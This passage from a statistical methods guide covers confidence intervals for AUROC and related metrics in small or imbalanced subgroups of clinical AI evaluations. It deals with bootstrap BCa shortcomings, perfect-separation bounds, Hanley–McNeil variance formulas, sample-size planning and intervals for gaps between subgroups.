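These figures are close to the 82 and 86 in the loan simulations with 5 and 10 positives, although placement values are not normal and those simulations used the basic interval. BCa can't correct the shortfall because $z_0$ and $a$ move both percentiles in the same direction. If the replicates are symmetric and unbiased, both corrections are zero and BCa returns the percentile interval unchanged, however few cases there are. Percentiles further out (about 0.1% and 99.9% for five values) would make the interval wide enough, but neither André and colleagues nor *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* tested such an interval.

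The analyst has to look at the number of cases in the smaller class to catch this failure, because the software's output doesn't show it. The histogram of replicates looks normal and the limits are stable from run to run.

The lack of distinct resamples is easier to see. Five positives can form only

$$\binom{2 \times 5-1}{5} = \binom{9}{5} = 126$$

different resamples, ignoring order. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* reports that 1,000 draws of five positives contained 117 different resamples on average, and only 52 if two of the five had the same score. With ten positives, the average was 983. The negatives add variety, but an AUROC depends only on the ranking, which removes some of it again. In the thirteen-case example the three best positives outrank every negative and are interchangeable, so there are only 21 resamples of the positives that differ in any way that matters.

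The signs of this problem are a histogram with a few tall spikes and a limit that is identical in every run or alternates between two values, as the lower percentile limit for the thirteen cases does. More replicates make the limits stable, but they cannot add kinds of positive cases that are missing from the sample.

### Ties and extreme percentiles

Some models produce only a few distinct scores, such as a risk grade from 1 to 5. Bootstrap AUROCs then often equal the original estimate, and the BCa limits depend on how the software counts these ties. For the thirteen cases, counting none of the ties as below the estimate puts the upper limit at a different percentile than counting half of them. The formula in the supplement by André and colleagues counts all of them, which would put the limit higher still, at the 95.4th percentile, although their code follows SciPy and counts half. If the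 three conventions give noticeably different limits, the BCa interval is not reliable for those data.

The logit interval depends less on such choices. When Kottas and colleagues grouped their scores into five categories, its median coverage was 95.4%, almost the same as with continuous scores, but coverage varied more between settings. The simulations by André and colleagues can't show how BCa performs with ties in AUROC, because smoothing the outputs removed the ties.

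In the extreme case, a model outputs only yes or no. Its AUROC equals balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, so the study's results for balanced accuracy apply. The typical percentile interval for balanced accuracy needed about 50 cases to reach 92.5% coverage, twice as many as for AUROC with continuous scores, and about 150 to reach 94%.

Extreme percentiles are a separate warning sign. More replicates steady a limit far out in a tail, but the limit can still depend on one patient's score. With the half-count, the lower BCa limit for the thirteen cases is at the 0.4th percentile, and nearly all the resamples that far out contain the weakest positive at least three times. Analysts should therefore print the two adjusted percentiles with the interval. When either is below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%, it is worth recomputing the interval without the most influential case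 to see how far the limit moves.

### Perfect and nearly perfect separation

When the AUROC is exactly 1 (perfect separation), the percentile and plain DeLong intervals have zero width and the logit interval is undefined. BCa also fails because $a$ is undefined and every replicate ties with the estimate, which makes $z_0$ minus infinity, zero or plus infinity, depending on how the software counts ties.

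Perfect separation is common in small subgroups. With 5 positives, 8 negatives, normally distributed scores and a true AUROC of 0.90, the scores separate the two classes perfectly in about one test set in five. Any method that returns an interval of 1 to 1 for those test sets has coverage of at most about 80%. Kottas and colleagues simulated 10,000 test sets with 20 cases in each class and a true AUROC of 0.9, and only 14 separated perfectly.

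A safe lower limit follows from a short argument. Suppose the smaller class has $m$ cases and the true AUROC is $A$.

1. Match each case in the smaller class with a different case in the larger class. This gives $m$ independent pairs.
2. Each pair is in the right order with probability at most $A$.
3. Perfect separation requires all $m$ pairs to be in order, so its probability is at most $A^m$.
4. If $A$ is below $0.025^{1/m}$, this probability is below 2.5%.

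The interval from $0.025^{1/m}$ to 1 therefore misses the true AUROC in at most 2.5% of test sets. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the cases are independent. The lower limit is 0.48 for 5 cases in the smaller class, 0.69 for 10, 0.83 for 20 and 0.93 for 50.

No better limit is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a model ranks 31% of positives below every negative, perhaps because they have a rare form of the disease, and the other 69% above every negative. Its population AUROC is 0.69. A test set with 10 positives contains none of the low-ranked ones with probability $0.69^{10}$, or about 2.5%, and the observed AUROC is then 1. Subgroup evaluations should account for this possibility, because the model may fail on a group of patients that nobody has recognised.

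Other fallbacks give higher limits because they assume more. The table compares them for two subgroups that both have an AUROC of 1.

| Lower 95% limit when AUROC is 1 | 5 positives, 8 negatives | 10 positives, 190 negatives | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile or plain DeLong | 1.00 | 1.00 | None, since the interval has no width |
| Continuity-corrected formula from Kottas and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.998 | Simulations with AUROC up to 0.91, where it did poorly with unequal classes |
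| Wilson interval on all cases | 0.77 | 0.98 | Simulations with AUROC up to 0.91 and equal classes |
| Normal scores with equal spread | 0.74 | 0.98 | Exact only if the scores really are normal |
| Wilson interval on the smaller class | 0.57 | 0.72 | A bound on the variance, but no simulations |
| $0.025^{1/m}$ | 0.48 | 0.69 | The argument above |

The Wilson interval is a formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 1. When the proportion is 1, its lower limit is $N/(N + 3.84)$ for $N$ cases. Kottas and colleagues applied it to AUROC by treating the AUROC as a proportion of the total number of cases. With 10 positives and 190 negatives, this assumes 200 independent observations, although only 10 of them show how the model scores positives. The continuity-corrected formula is worse, because its standard error is 0 at an AUROC of 1, so the interval extends only $1/(2N)$ below 1.

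An AUROC just below 1 is as dangerous as an AUROC of exactly 1 and easier to overlook, because the software reports an interval without a warning. Suppose one of the 10 positives scores below one of the 190 negatives and every other pair is ranked correctly. The AUROC is 0.9995 and the logit interval is 0.99 to 1.00. If that pair were also ranked correctly, the safe lower limit would be 0.69, so the slightly worse result makes the model look far better. Bootstrap intervals have the same defect, since no resample can contain a positive that scores lower than the observed ones.

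The Wilson interval based on the size of the smaller class is more cautious here, with a lower limit of 0.72. The matching argument gives it some support. The share of correctly ordered pairs in one matching is a proportion of $m$ independent pairs, so its variance is about $A(1-A)/m$. The AUROC averages that share over all possible matchings, and averaging cannot increase the variance. The Wilson formula still relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for ten cases.

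### Accuracy, recall and F1

Metrics computed from yes-or-no decisions have the same weakness near 1. André and colleagues examined the 15 combinations in which the percentile interval for accuracy had unusually low coverage at 50 cases, and all 15 came from imbalanced data sets. Seven involved models with 98% accuracy on skin images, only 2% of which were positive, and the intervals for these models had coverage of 57% to 69%.

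A model that labels all of those skin images negative is right 98.2% of the time. It makes no errors in $0.982^{50}$, or 40%, of test sets with 50 cases. The accuracy interval is then 1 to 1, which misses the true value of 0.982, so coverage can be at most 60%, close to what the simulations showed. Imbalance caused this failure by pushing accuracy close to 1, but in most of the other failures accuracy was below 0.2.

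For balanced accuracy, coverage on the same images fell as low as 8%. A test set of 50 usually has two positives or fewer, and if the model misses them all, recall is zero in every resample that contains a positive. There is no comparable table of coverage failures for AUROC, but a test set of 50 skin images would have no positives 40% of the time, leaving AUROC undefined.

Accuracy is a single proportion, so the Wilson formula can be used instead of the bootstrap. With ten cases, the Wilson interval had median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile interval and 88% for BCa. BCa's advantage for AUROC therefore does not carry over to accuracy. The differences were negligible with 50 or more cases.

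Anglin simulated proportions between 0.5 and 0.95 with 10 to 250 cases and reached similar conclusions. The textbook interval often had coverage below 90% with fewer than 50 cases and a high proportion, and sometimes 60% or lower. BCa did better than the percentile interval but still fell short when the sample was small and the proportion high. The Wilson interval and the similar Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula, both did well.

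Anglin's own method, the pseudo-count bootstrap, applies the same idea to resampling. It adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data, resamples from the enlarged set, and takes the usual percentiles. If a model finds all five positives, the enlarged set has six successes and one failure. A resample of seven then contains three or more failures 6.5% of the time and four or more 1.0% of the time, so the 2.5th percentile is four successes out of seven. The interval is 0.57 to 1.00, almost the same as the Wilson interval, whereas the ordinary bootstrap gives 1 to 1.

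With a true recall of 0.80 and five positives, the ordinary percentile interval covered the true value only 67% of the time. The pseudo-count interval misses it only when the model finds one positive or none, so its coverage is 99%, which is conservative. In Anglin's simulations, the pseudo-count interval consistently had at least 95% coverage and was no wider than the BCa interval.

The method is most useful for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which has no simple interval formula. The analyst adds one invented case, or pseudo-count, to each of the four possible outcomes: true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. With 10% positives and 30 to 100 cases, the percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage, while the pseudo-count interval was almost always at 95%. Thirty cases at that rate contain about three positives, so the invented cases pull F1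 strongly towards 0.5.

Anglin proposes the method for proportions and F1, not for AUROC. Using it for AUROC requires giving each invented case a score, and the result can depend heavily on the scores chosen. For example, the subgroup with 10 positives and 190 negatives has an AUROC of 1. Adding a positive scored below all the other cases and a negative scored above them lowers the AUROC to 0.90, but giving both invented cases the same score, midway between the two classes, lowers it only to 0.9998.

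### Which interval to use

For an ordinary AUROC on independent cases, the logit interval has the most direct support, and it is quick to compute. André and colleagues didn't test the logit interval, and Kottas and colleagues didn't test any bootstrap, so neither study shows whether BCa performs as well. BCa is more useful where the logit formula does not directly apply, as with an AUROC averaged over several classes. For an ordinary AUROC, computing both intervals is a quick check. If they differ by more than a few hundredths, the sample probably is too small or has too many tied scores for either to be reliable.

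In the AUROC rows, the number of cases is the size of the smaller class, usually the positives. The cut-offs between rows are rough because the simulations covered only a few sizes.

| Metric and estimate | Cases | Interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC up to about 0.9 | 50 or more | Logit or BCa | Logit coverage about 95% in Kottas and colleagues; BCa evidence mainly from micro averages in André and colleagues |
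| AUROC up to about 0.9 | 20 to 49 | Logit, with BCa as a check | Logit coverage 95% to 96% with 20 per class in Kottas and colleagues; basic bootstrap 88% to 97% in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* |
| AUROC up to about 0.9 | 10 to 19 | Logit | Slightly below 95% with nine negatives per positive in Kottas and colleagues, from pooled results |
| AUROC up to about 0.9 | 5 to 9 | Logit, as a rough guide only | No separate test of the logit interval; plain interval 81% to 88% with five positives in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* |
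| AUROC, any value | Fewer than 5 | None to rely on, though the limit for an AUROC of 1 still holds | Four positives appear only in the pooled results of Kottas and colleagues |
| AUROC above about 0.9 but below 1 | Any | Logit, plus the Wilson interval on the smaller class | No simulations in these studies; the variance bound supports the Wilson interval |
| AUROC exactly 1 | Any | $0.025^{1/m}$ to 1 | Mathematical argument; no simulation needed |
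| AUROC from scores with few distinct values | 20 or more | Logit | Five categories in Kottas and colleagues; BCa untested with ties |
| Accuracy, recall, specificity | 10 or more in the denominator | Wilson or Agresti–Coull | Simulations by Anglin; Wilson also in André and colleagues |
| F1 | 30 or more in total | Pseudo-count bootstrap | Simulations by Anglin with 10% positives |
| Balanced accuracy | Dozens in each class | Percentile | André and colleagues; severe failures when one class is rare |
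| Average of a per-case score | Under 50 | Student's t | 92.5% against 88% to 89% for bootstrap intervals with 10 cases in André and colleagues |
| Average of a per-case score | 50 or more | BCa | As reliable as Student's t in André and colleagues |
| Median of a per-case score | Any | Percentile, not BCa | BCa coverage fell as samples grew in André and colleagues |

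## How subgroup size sets the width of the interval

Even with a good interval method, an interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. A subgroup that makes up 2% of a test set therefore has an interval about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times as wide as the whole set's. This assumes that the model performs equally well in the subgroup and that positives are equally common there.

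The rule works well when both assumptions roughly hold. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a released model on 45,878 patients, 47.2% of whom had structural heart disease, in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. The 31,775 white patients outnumber the 2,116 Hispanic patients by fifteen to one, so the rule predicts an interval 3.9 times as wide for Hispanic patients. The published half-widths are 0.005 for white patients and 0.021 for Hispanic patients, a ratio of about four.

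The rule fails when positives are much rarer in one analysis than in another. On all 45,878 patients, the half-width is 0.004 for structural heart disease as a whole and 0.027 for pericardial effusion, a build-up of fluid around the heart that 0.6% of the patients had. The interval for effusion is more than six times as wide because only about 275 patients are positive for it.

### The Hanley–McNeil formula

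Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper contains a formula that predicts the standard error of an AUROC from the class sizes. With $m$ positives, $n$ negatives and a true AUROC of $A$,

$$\text{Var} = \frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outrank one randomly chosen negative. $Q_2$ is the probability that one randomly chosen positive outranks two randomly chosen negatives.

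The AUROC is an average over $mn$ pairs, and each of the three terms in the numerator accounts for one source of its variance. The first, $A(1-A)$, is the variance of a single pair, which is either in order or not. It would be the only term if all pairs were independent. But each pair shares its negative with $m-1$ other pairs, and the covariance between two such pairs is $Q_1 - A^2$. Each pair also shares its positive with $n-1$ others, with covariance $Q_2 - A^2$.

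$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the scores are distributed, which nobody knows before collecting the data. Hanley and McNeil therefore assume that the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, which gives two shortcuts:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUROC of 0.85, $Q_1 = 0.7391$, $Q_2 = 0.7811$ and $A^2 = 0.7225$. Subtracting $A^2$ from each $Q$ gives covariances of 0.0166 for pairs that share a negative and 0.0586 for pairs that share a positive. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the three terms in the numerator of the variance are 0.13, 0.15 and 5.21. Dividing their sum by 900 gives a variance of 0.0061, so the standard error is 0.078 and the half-width of a 95% interval is 0.153.

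The third term makes up 95% of the total. Divided by $mn$, it is almost exactly $(Q_2-A^2)/m$, which does not depend on $n$, so adding negatives does not reduce it.

### Ten positives and any number of negatives

The table applies the formula to an AUROC of 0.85. The first five rows have 10% positives. The last column converts the standard error into a logit interval around an estimate of 0.85.

| Cases | Positives | Negatives | Half-width | Logit interval |
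|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.153 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 0.108 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.068 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.048 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.022 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited | 0.150 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.054 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

The interval for a 2% subgroup is seven times as wide as the interval for the whole test set (first and fifth rows). With only 10 positives, adding unlimited negatives reduces the half-width only from 0.153 to 0.150. A balanced group of 200 cases has a narrower interval than a group of 500 with 10% positives, because it has twice as many positives.

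*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), a simulation study prompted by work on suicide-risk models, found that how much the AUROC varies and how well its intervals cover the true value depend on the size of the smaller class, not on the event rate. The AUROC can therefore be reliable for a disease that affects one patient in a thousand if the test set has 200 patients with it.

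Subgroups with a single positive show the opposite extreme. *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* reports an AUROC of 0.000 for 28 men, only one of whom had mild cognitive impairment. That AUROC is one man's placement value, the fraction of the other 27 men whom the model scored below him. The paper attributes the result to a model trained mostly on women, which may be true, but an impaired man who happened to drive unusually well could produce the same figure.

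Small counts are common in audits. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, divided its patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. If 10% of the median subgroup were positive and the AUROC were 0.85, the interval's half-width would be 0.087.

### Higher AUROCs have narrower, more lopsided intervals

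The half-width also depends on the AUROC itself. The next table uses 50 positives and 450 negatives throughout.

| AUROC | Half-width | Logit interval | Distance below | Distance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.084 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.090 | 0.077 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.086 | 0.065 |
| 0.90 | 0.058 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.064 | 0.029 |

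At an AUROC of 0.95, the interval is half as wide as at 0.70, but it extends more than twice as far below the estimate as above it. Even this narrower interval leaves considerable uncertainty about the error rate, since an interval of 0.89 to 0.98 means that the share of misordered pairs could be anywhere from 2% to 11%, a fivefold range.

Hanley and McNeil noticed the lopsidedness in simulations and proposed a way to judge when it matters. They calculate how many independent pairs would give the same standard error, $A(1-A)/\text{Var}$, and multiply by $1-A$ to get the expected number of misordered pairs. If this is below 5, a symmetric interval is a poor approximation. The subgroup with 10 positives and 90 negatives is equivalent to 21 independent pairs, with about 3 expected to be misordered, which is below the cutoff. With 20 positives and 180 negatives the expected number is 6, just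 above the cutoff, but the logit interval is still visibly lopsided.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The variance formula is exact for scores without ties if the true $A$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are known, so the approximation comes from the two shortcuts. At an AUROC of 0.85, the exponential model assumes that the positives' scores are spread 5.7 times as widely as the negatives'. Hanley and McNeil compared it with several other distributions and found that the choice of distribution hardly affected the standard error, though the exponential model gave slightly larger values for AUROCs of 0.80 or more.

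That reassurance depends on having similar numbers of positives and negatives. Swapping the class sizes in the first example, to 90 positives and 10 negatives, reduces the predicted half-width from 0.153 to 0.095. This difference comes entirely from the assumed spreads, not from AUROC itself.

A useful alternative is to assume normal scores with the same spread in both classes. The variance function by Shu and Zou then simplifies to

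$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\pi}{6}\,\varphi(z)^2\left(1+\frac{z^2}{4}\right)\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right)$$

where $z = \Phi^{-1}(A)$ and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The result includes their factor of $\pi/3$, which allows for the slightly lower precision of the DeLong method compared with a method that relies on the scores being normal. For 10 positives and 90 negatives, or the reverse, the half-width is 0.124.

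Two 2026 studies, one by Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues and the other by Otabor and colleagues, give enough detail to test both formulas. The first, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, reports AUROCs and intervals for subgroups of 9,806 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,042 died within 30 days. Most of the positive counts below are the published group sizes multiplied by the published event rates.

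| Group | Cases | Positives | AUROC | Published half-width | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, all | 9,806 | 1,042 | 0.897 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Intensive care, Black | 895 | 69 | 0.906 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Intensive care, Hispanic | 348 | 28 | 0.878 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| Intensive care, Asian | 272 | 33 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.061 |
| Heart disease, Hispanic | 2,116 | 802 | 0.778 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
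| Pericardial effusion, all | 45,878 | 275 | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Where positives are common, both formulas match the published interval. Where they are rare, the normal version comes much closer than the exponential version, which gives an interval 25% to 50% too wide. Small samples don't explain this error, since it occurs even with 1,042 positives. The positives' placement values in these data probably vary less than the exponential model assumes. Both studies used patients from the same Boston hospital, though, and the results could differ for another model or population.

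Neither formula gives an upper bound on the variance, but the matching argument used for perfect separation shows that it is at most about $A(1-A)/m$. With 10 positives and an AUROC of 0.85, this bound gives a half-width of 0.22. Shu and Zou also mention that using the exponential variance can lead to samples that are too small.

A bootstrap interval differs from one calculated with the formulas because it uses the observed scores instead of an assumed distribution. For the thirteen-case example, the exponential formula gives a standard error of 0.103, while the stratified replicates have a standard deviation of 0.089. The bootstrap width also varies between test sets of the same size, and a single half-width can't describe an asymmetric BCa interval. The formulas are therefore better for planning and for checking published results, but the final interval is better calculated from the observed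 data.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports an interval that such a check would flag. For 1,696 chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, it gives an AUROC of 0.91 with a half-width of 0.08 for detecting an enlarged heart. It doesn't give the number of positives in this group but states that 10% to 24% of the images in such subgroups are positive. Ten percent would be 170 positives, for which the exponential formula gives a half-width of 0.03. Even the worst-case variance gives 0.043 if the images are independent. Either the subgroup has far fewer positives than the paper implies or one of the published figures is wrong.

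### How many cases to collect

André and colleagues found that the sample needed for a reliable and precise interval ranged from tens to thousands of cases, depending on the task and metric. For an AUROC, turning the Hanley–McNeil formula around gives an estimate. For a half-width $h$,

$$m \approx \frac{1.96^2}{h^2}\left(Q_2 - A^2 + \frac{m}{n}(Q_1-A^2)\right)$$

The proportion of positives determines the ratio $m/n$. If 10% of cases are positive, estimating an AUROC of 0.85 with a half-width of 0.05 requires about 93 positives among 930 cases. The normal version of the calculation gives 62 among 620. Halving the half-width to 0.025 quadruples the required sample size in both calculations.

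If the subgroup makes up 2% of patients, a random test set needs about 46,500 patients to include 930 from the subgroup. Comparing two subgroups takes still more, because both estimates are uncertain.

Planning for a half-width has a weakness: the interval turns out wider than planned about half the time. Shu and Zou instead ask how many cases are needed for the lower limit of the interval to exceed a chosen value $A_0$ with a stated probability, which they call assurance. For 95% logit intervals, the total number of cases is

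$$N = \left(\frac{z_\beta + 1.96}{\text{logit}(A)-\text{logit}(A_0)}\right)^2 \times \frac{f(A)}{A^2(1-A)^2} \times \frac{\pi}{3}$$

Here $f(A)$ is the variance of the estimated AUROC multiplied by $N$, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% assurance and 0 for 50%.

One worked example is a heart-scan method with a true AUROC of 0.92, where a researcher wants the interval's lower limit to be at least 0.80. With 1.6 controls for every patient with the disease, an 80% chance of reaching that limit (the "assurance") takes 36 patients with the disease and 57 without, or 93 people. An assurance of 90% takes 125 people. The original study had 50 people, which gives an assurance of 53%.

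By the same method, a subgroup with 10% positives and an expected AUROC of 0.85 needs about 780 cases for an even chance that the interval's lower limit reaches 0.80, and about 1,600 cases, 160 of them positive, for an 80% chance. Going from a 50% to an 80% chance takes about twice as many cases at any AUROC, so someone who has planned for an expected width can double the sample to get 80% assurance.

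In 10,000 simulated studies per setting, sample sizes planned for 80% assurance achieved 79% to 87%. An older variance function, which does not require the relative spread of the two classes, gave a sample size of 650 cases instead of 412 in one setting and achieved 97% assurance. The simulations had at most two controls per positive, so they don't directly test the nine-to-one ratio in the subgroup example.

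For metrics that are simple proportions, Anglin tabulated the number of cases needed. The figures are for 95% intervals from the pseudo-count bootstrap.

| Expected value | Half-width 0.10 | Half-width 0.05 | Half-width 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 320 | 1,282 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 243 | 978 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 138 | 547 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 78 | 297 |

The sample size needed for a given interval width counts only the cases in the metric's denominator. For recall, these are the positives, and for precision, the cases the model flags as positive. An expected recall of 0.90 with a half-width of 0.05 needs 138 positives, or 1,380 cases if 10% are positive. A subgroup of 138 cases in total would have only about 14 positives at that rate, and the half-width would be well above 0.10.

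Recall also needs more positives than an AUROC of the same value to get an interval of the same width. At a value of 0.85 and a half-width of 0.05, Anglin's figure for recall is 194 positives, while the exponential formula for AUROC gives 93. Recall uses only whether a positive's score clears the cut-off, while AUROC uses the score's rank among all the negatives.

### Oversampling a rare subgroup

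An evaluator can narrow a rare subgroup's interval without enlarging the whole test set by collecting more cases from the subgroup than its share of the population. Suppose the budget covers labeling 5,000 cases and the subgroup makes up 2% of patients. A random sample would include about 100 of them. Taking 1,000 cases from the subgroup and 4,000 from everyone else reduces the half-width of the subgroup's interval from 0.153 to 0.048, if 10% of its cases are positive and its AUROC is 0.85.

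Oversampling gives the subgroup 20% of the test cases but only 2% of the population, so a plain average over the test set gives it ten times its proper weight. If accuracy is 0.80 in the subgroup and 0.90 elsewhere, the true overall accuracy is 0.898, but the plain average would be 0.88. Weighting the two parts by their population shares corrects this. The weighted average is less precise than one from 5,000 randomly chosen cases, because 98% of its weight is on 4,000 of them. Its interval is about 10% wider, a small loss of precision given that the subgroup's interval is less than a third as wide.

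An evaluator can also oversample positives within the subgroup. Under the exponential formula, 117 positives and 117 negatives give a half-width of 0.05, so the evaluator needs 234 cases instead of 930. This saves money when running or reviewing each test case is the main expense, but at 10% prevalence someone still has to screen about 1,170 members of the subgroup to find 117 positives.

Adding randomly chosen positives changes precision but not the true AUROC, recall or specificity. A model with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has a precision of 0.47 when 10% of cases are positive, and 0.89 when half are, so the evaluator has to recalculate precision for the real prevalence. The sampling design also fixes the class counts in each subgroup, so the bootstrap should be stratified by class and subgroup.

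The extra positives must also resemble the cases the model will be used on. More patients with a rare disease are easy to find at a specialist clinic, but they may be sicker and easier to detect than those in the original sample. If so, the interval narrows around an AUROC that is too high.

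## Comparing performance between subgroups

Claims about fairness usually concern a performance gap, the difference in a metric between two subgroups or between the best and worst of several. An auditor might find an AUROC of 0.85 for younger patients and 0.75 for older ones. Both figures are estimated from samples, so the gap of 0.10 is more uncertain than either figure alone.

### An interval for the gap between two groups

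If no patient belongs to both groups, they are independent samples, and the bootstrap resamples each one separately.

1. Decide which AUROC to subtract from which before looking at the results.
2. Draw a resample of each group, keeping its original numbers of positives and negatives.
3. Compute the two AUROCs and subtract. The difference is one replicate.
4. Repeat, and compute the BCa limits as for a single AUROC, with one change to the acceleration.

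The order in step 1 matters because the absolute gap can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive, a bias the signed difference doesn't have.

The acceleration changes because the gap is a difference. Leaving out a low-ranked positive from the first group raises the gap, but leaving one out from the second group lowers it. The influence of a case in the second group therefore has its sign reversed. For group $g$, let $T_g$ be the sum of squared influences and $S_g$ the sum of cubed influences, each divided by class size squared or cubed as before. Then

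$$a = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{6\,(T_1 + T_2)^{3/2}}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so the variances add. Cubing keeps it, so the skewness of one group offsets the skewness of the other.

For the thirteen-case example, $T = 0.00675$, $S = -0.0001894$ and $a = -0.057$. If we compare this group with an exact copy of itself, the two groups' cubed terms cancel and $a = 0$. If we compare it with a group that has the same mix of placement values but ten times as many cases, the larger group's $S$ is only a hundredth as large, and $a = -0.049$. The gap between these two groups has 86% of the small group's skewness.

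*Beyond Normality* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare two versions of a website, derives the same result for the difference between two averages. The skewness is zero if the groups have equal size, variance and skewness. Otherwise, a symmetric test errs mostly in one direction, towards either false approvals or false rejections. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) simulates an extreme case, with strongly skewed data in one small and one large group. A t test at the 5% level found a nonexistent difference 17% of the time. Subgroup audits usually compare a small group with a large one, so an asymmetric interval such as BCa is worth using.

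BCa doesn't correct for bootstrap replicates that vary too little, so its interval for the difference between two small subgroups is still too narrow, as it is for a single AUROC. André and colleagues tested intervals for individual metric values, not differences, so there is less evidence on BCa's coverage for differences.

In SciPy, the analyst passes four samples (the positives and negatives of each group) and a function that subtracts one AUROC from the other, which takes care of the sign reversal. The SciPy documentation's example for a difference between two averages uses the basic interval, so anyone who copies it needs to change the method to BCa. Ho's *confint_2group_diff.py* also leaves out one case from one group while keeping the other whole. It counts only replicates strictly below the estimate, so it is less suitable for an AUROC gap when many replicates equal the estimate.

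### How large a gap a comparison can detect

The variances of the two AUROCs add, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

Suppose both groups have a true AUROC of 0.85 and 10% positives. The exponential version of the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.025 for a group of 1,000 and 0.078 for a group of 100. The difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of 0.082, so its 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 0.16.

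The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the comparison would find significant with 80% probability. The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of estimates to pass that line:

$$\text{MDD} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}$$

In this case it is 0.23. The table compares a group of 1,000 with groups of different sizes.

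| Cases in the second group | Positives | Half-width of the gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the first row comes from the smaller group. Even with unlimited cases in the larger group, the minimum detectable difference would fall only to 0.22. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 3,800 cases in each group, 380 of them positive.

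The formula that assumes normal scores is less pessimistic and gives 0.19 for the first row. But both calculations hold the small group's standard error fixed, although it rises as the group's AUROC falls. With that increase included, if the small group is the worse one, the exponential formula gives a required true gap of about 0.29 for 80% power, which would put the small group's AUROC at 0.56, close to guessing.

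A non-significant gap is therefore weak evidence of equality. If the model's true AUROC is 0.85 in the group of 1,000 and 0.75 in the group of 100, the gap will be significant only about 18% of the time. An auditor who wants to show that the model performs about equally well in two groups should choose a tolerable gap in advance, such as 0.05, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05. An interval with a half-width of 0.16 is too wide to fit in that range.

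The interval for the gap between two groups can exclude zero even when the groups' separate intervals overlap, so comparing the separate intervals by eye is not a substitute for computing it. For example, two groups of 1,000 cases, each with 100 positives, might have estimated AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.77. Their plain intervals, 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.71 to 0.83, overlap, but the interval for the gap is 0.01 to 0.15. The separate intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here 0.104, while the gap's interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds the square root of the sum of their squares, here 0.074. If the groups are independent, intervals that don't overlap imply a significant gap, but when they overlap, the gap may or may not be significant.

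For a quick check on a BCa interval, we can combine the two logit intervals. The gap is smallest when the first AUROC is near its lower limit and the second near its upper limit, so those two distances determine the lower limit of the gap. With estimates of 0.85 in the group of 1,000 and 0.75 in the group of 100, the logit intervals are 0.80 to 0.89 and 0.53 to 0.89. The limits for the gap are

$$0.10 - \sqrt{0.055^2 + 0.137^2} = -0.05, \qquad 0.10 + \sqrt{0.042^2 + 0.217^2} = 0.32$$

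The plain interval is −0.09 to 0.29. Both intervals include zero and a gap large enough to make the model useless for the smaller group.

### Comparing a group with everyone else

Auditors often set a subgroup's figure beside the figure for the whole test set. The whole contains the subgroup, so the two estimates are not independent, and the gap is diluted. For an average such as accuracy, if the subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the cases, then

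$$\text{group} - \text{whole} = (1-w)\,(\text{group} - \text{everyone else})$$

If women make up half of a test set and their accuracy is 0.06 below the men's, it is only 0.03 below the overall accuracy. A significance test that treats the women and the whole test set as independent samples also uses a standard error 1.7 times too large, so a gap that is 2.5 standard errors from zero in a correct test appears to be only 1.4 from zero.

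Comparing the group with its complement, all the cases outside it, avoids both problems. The overall AUROC has another drawback as a reference because it includes pairs that combine a positive from one group with a negative from another, which neither group's own AUROC counts.

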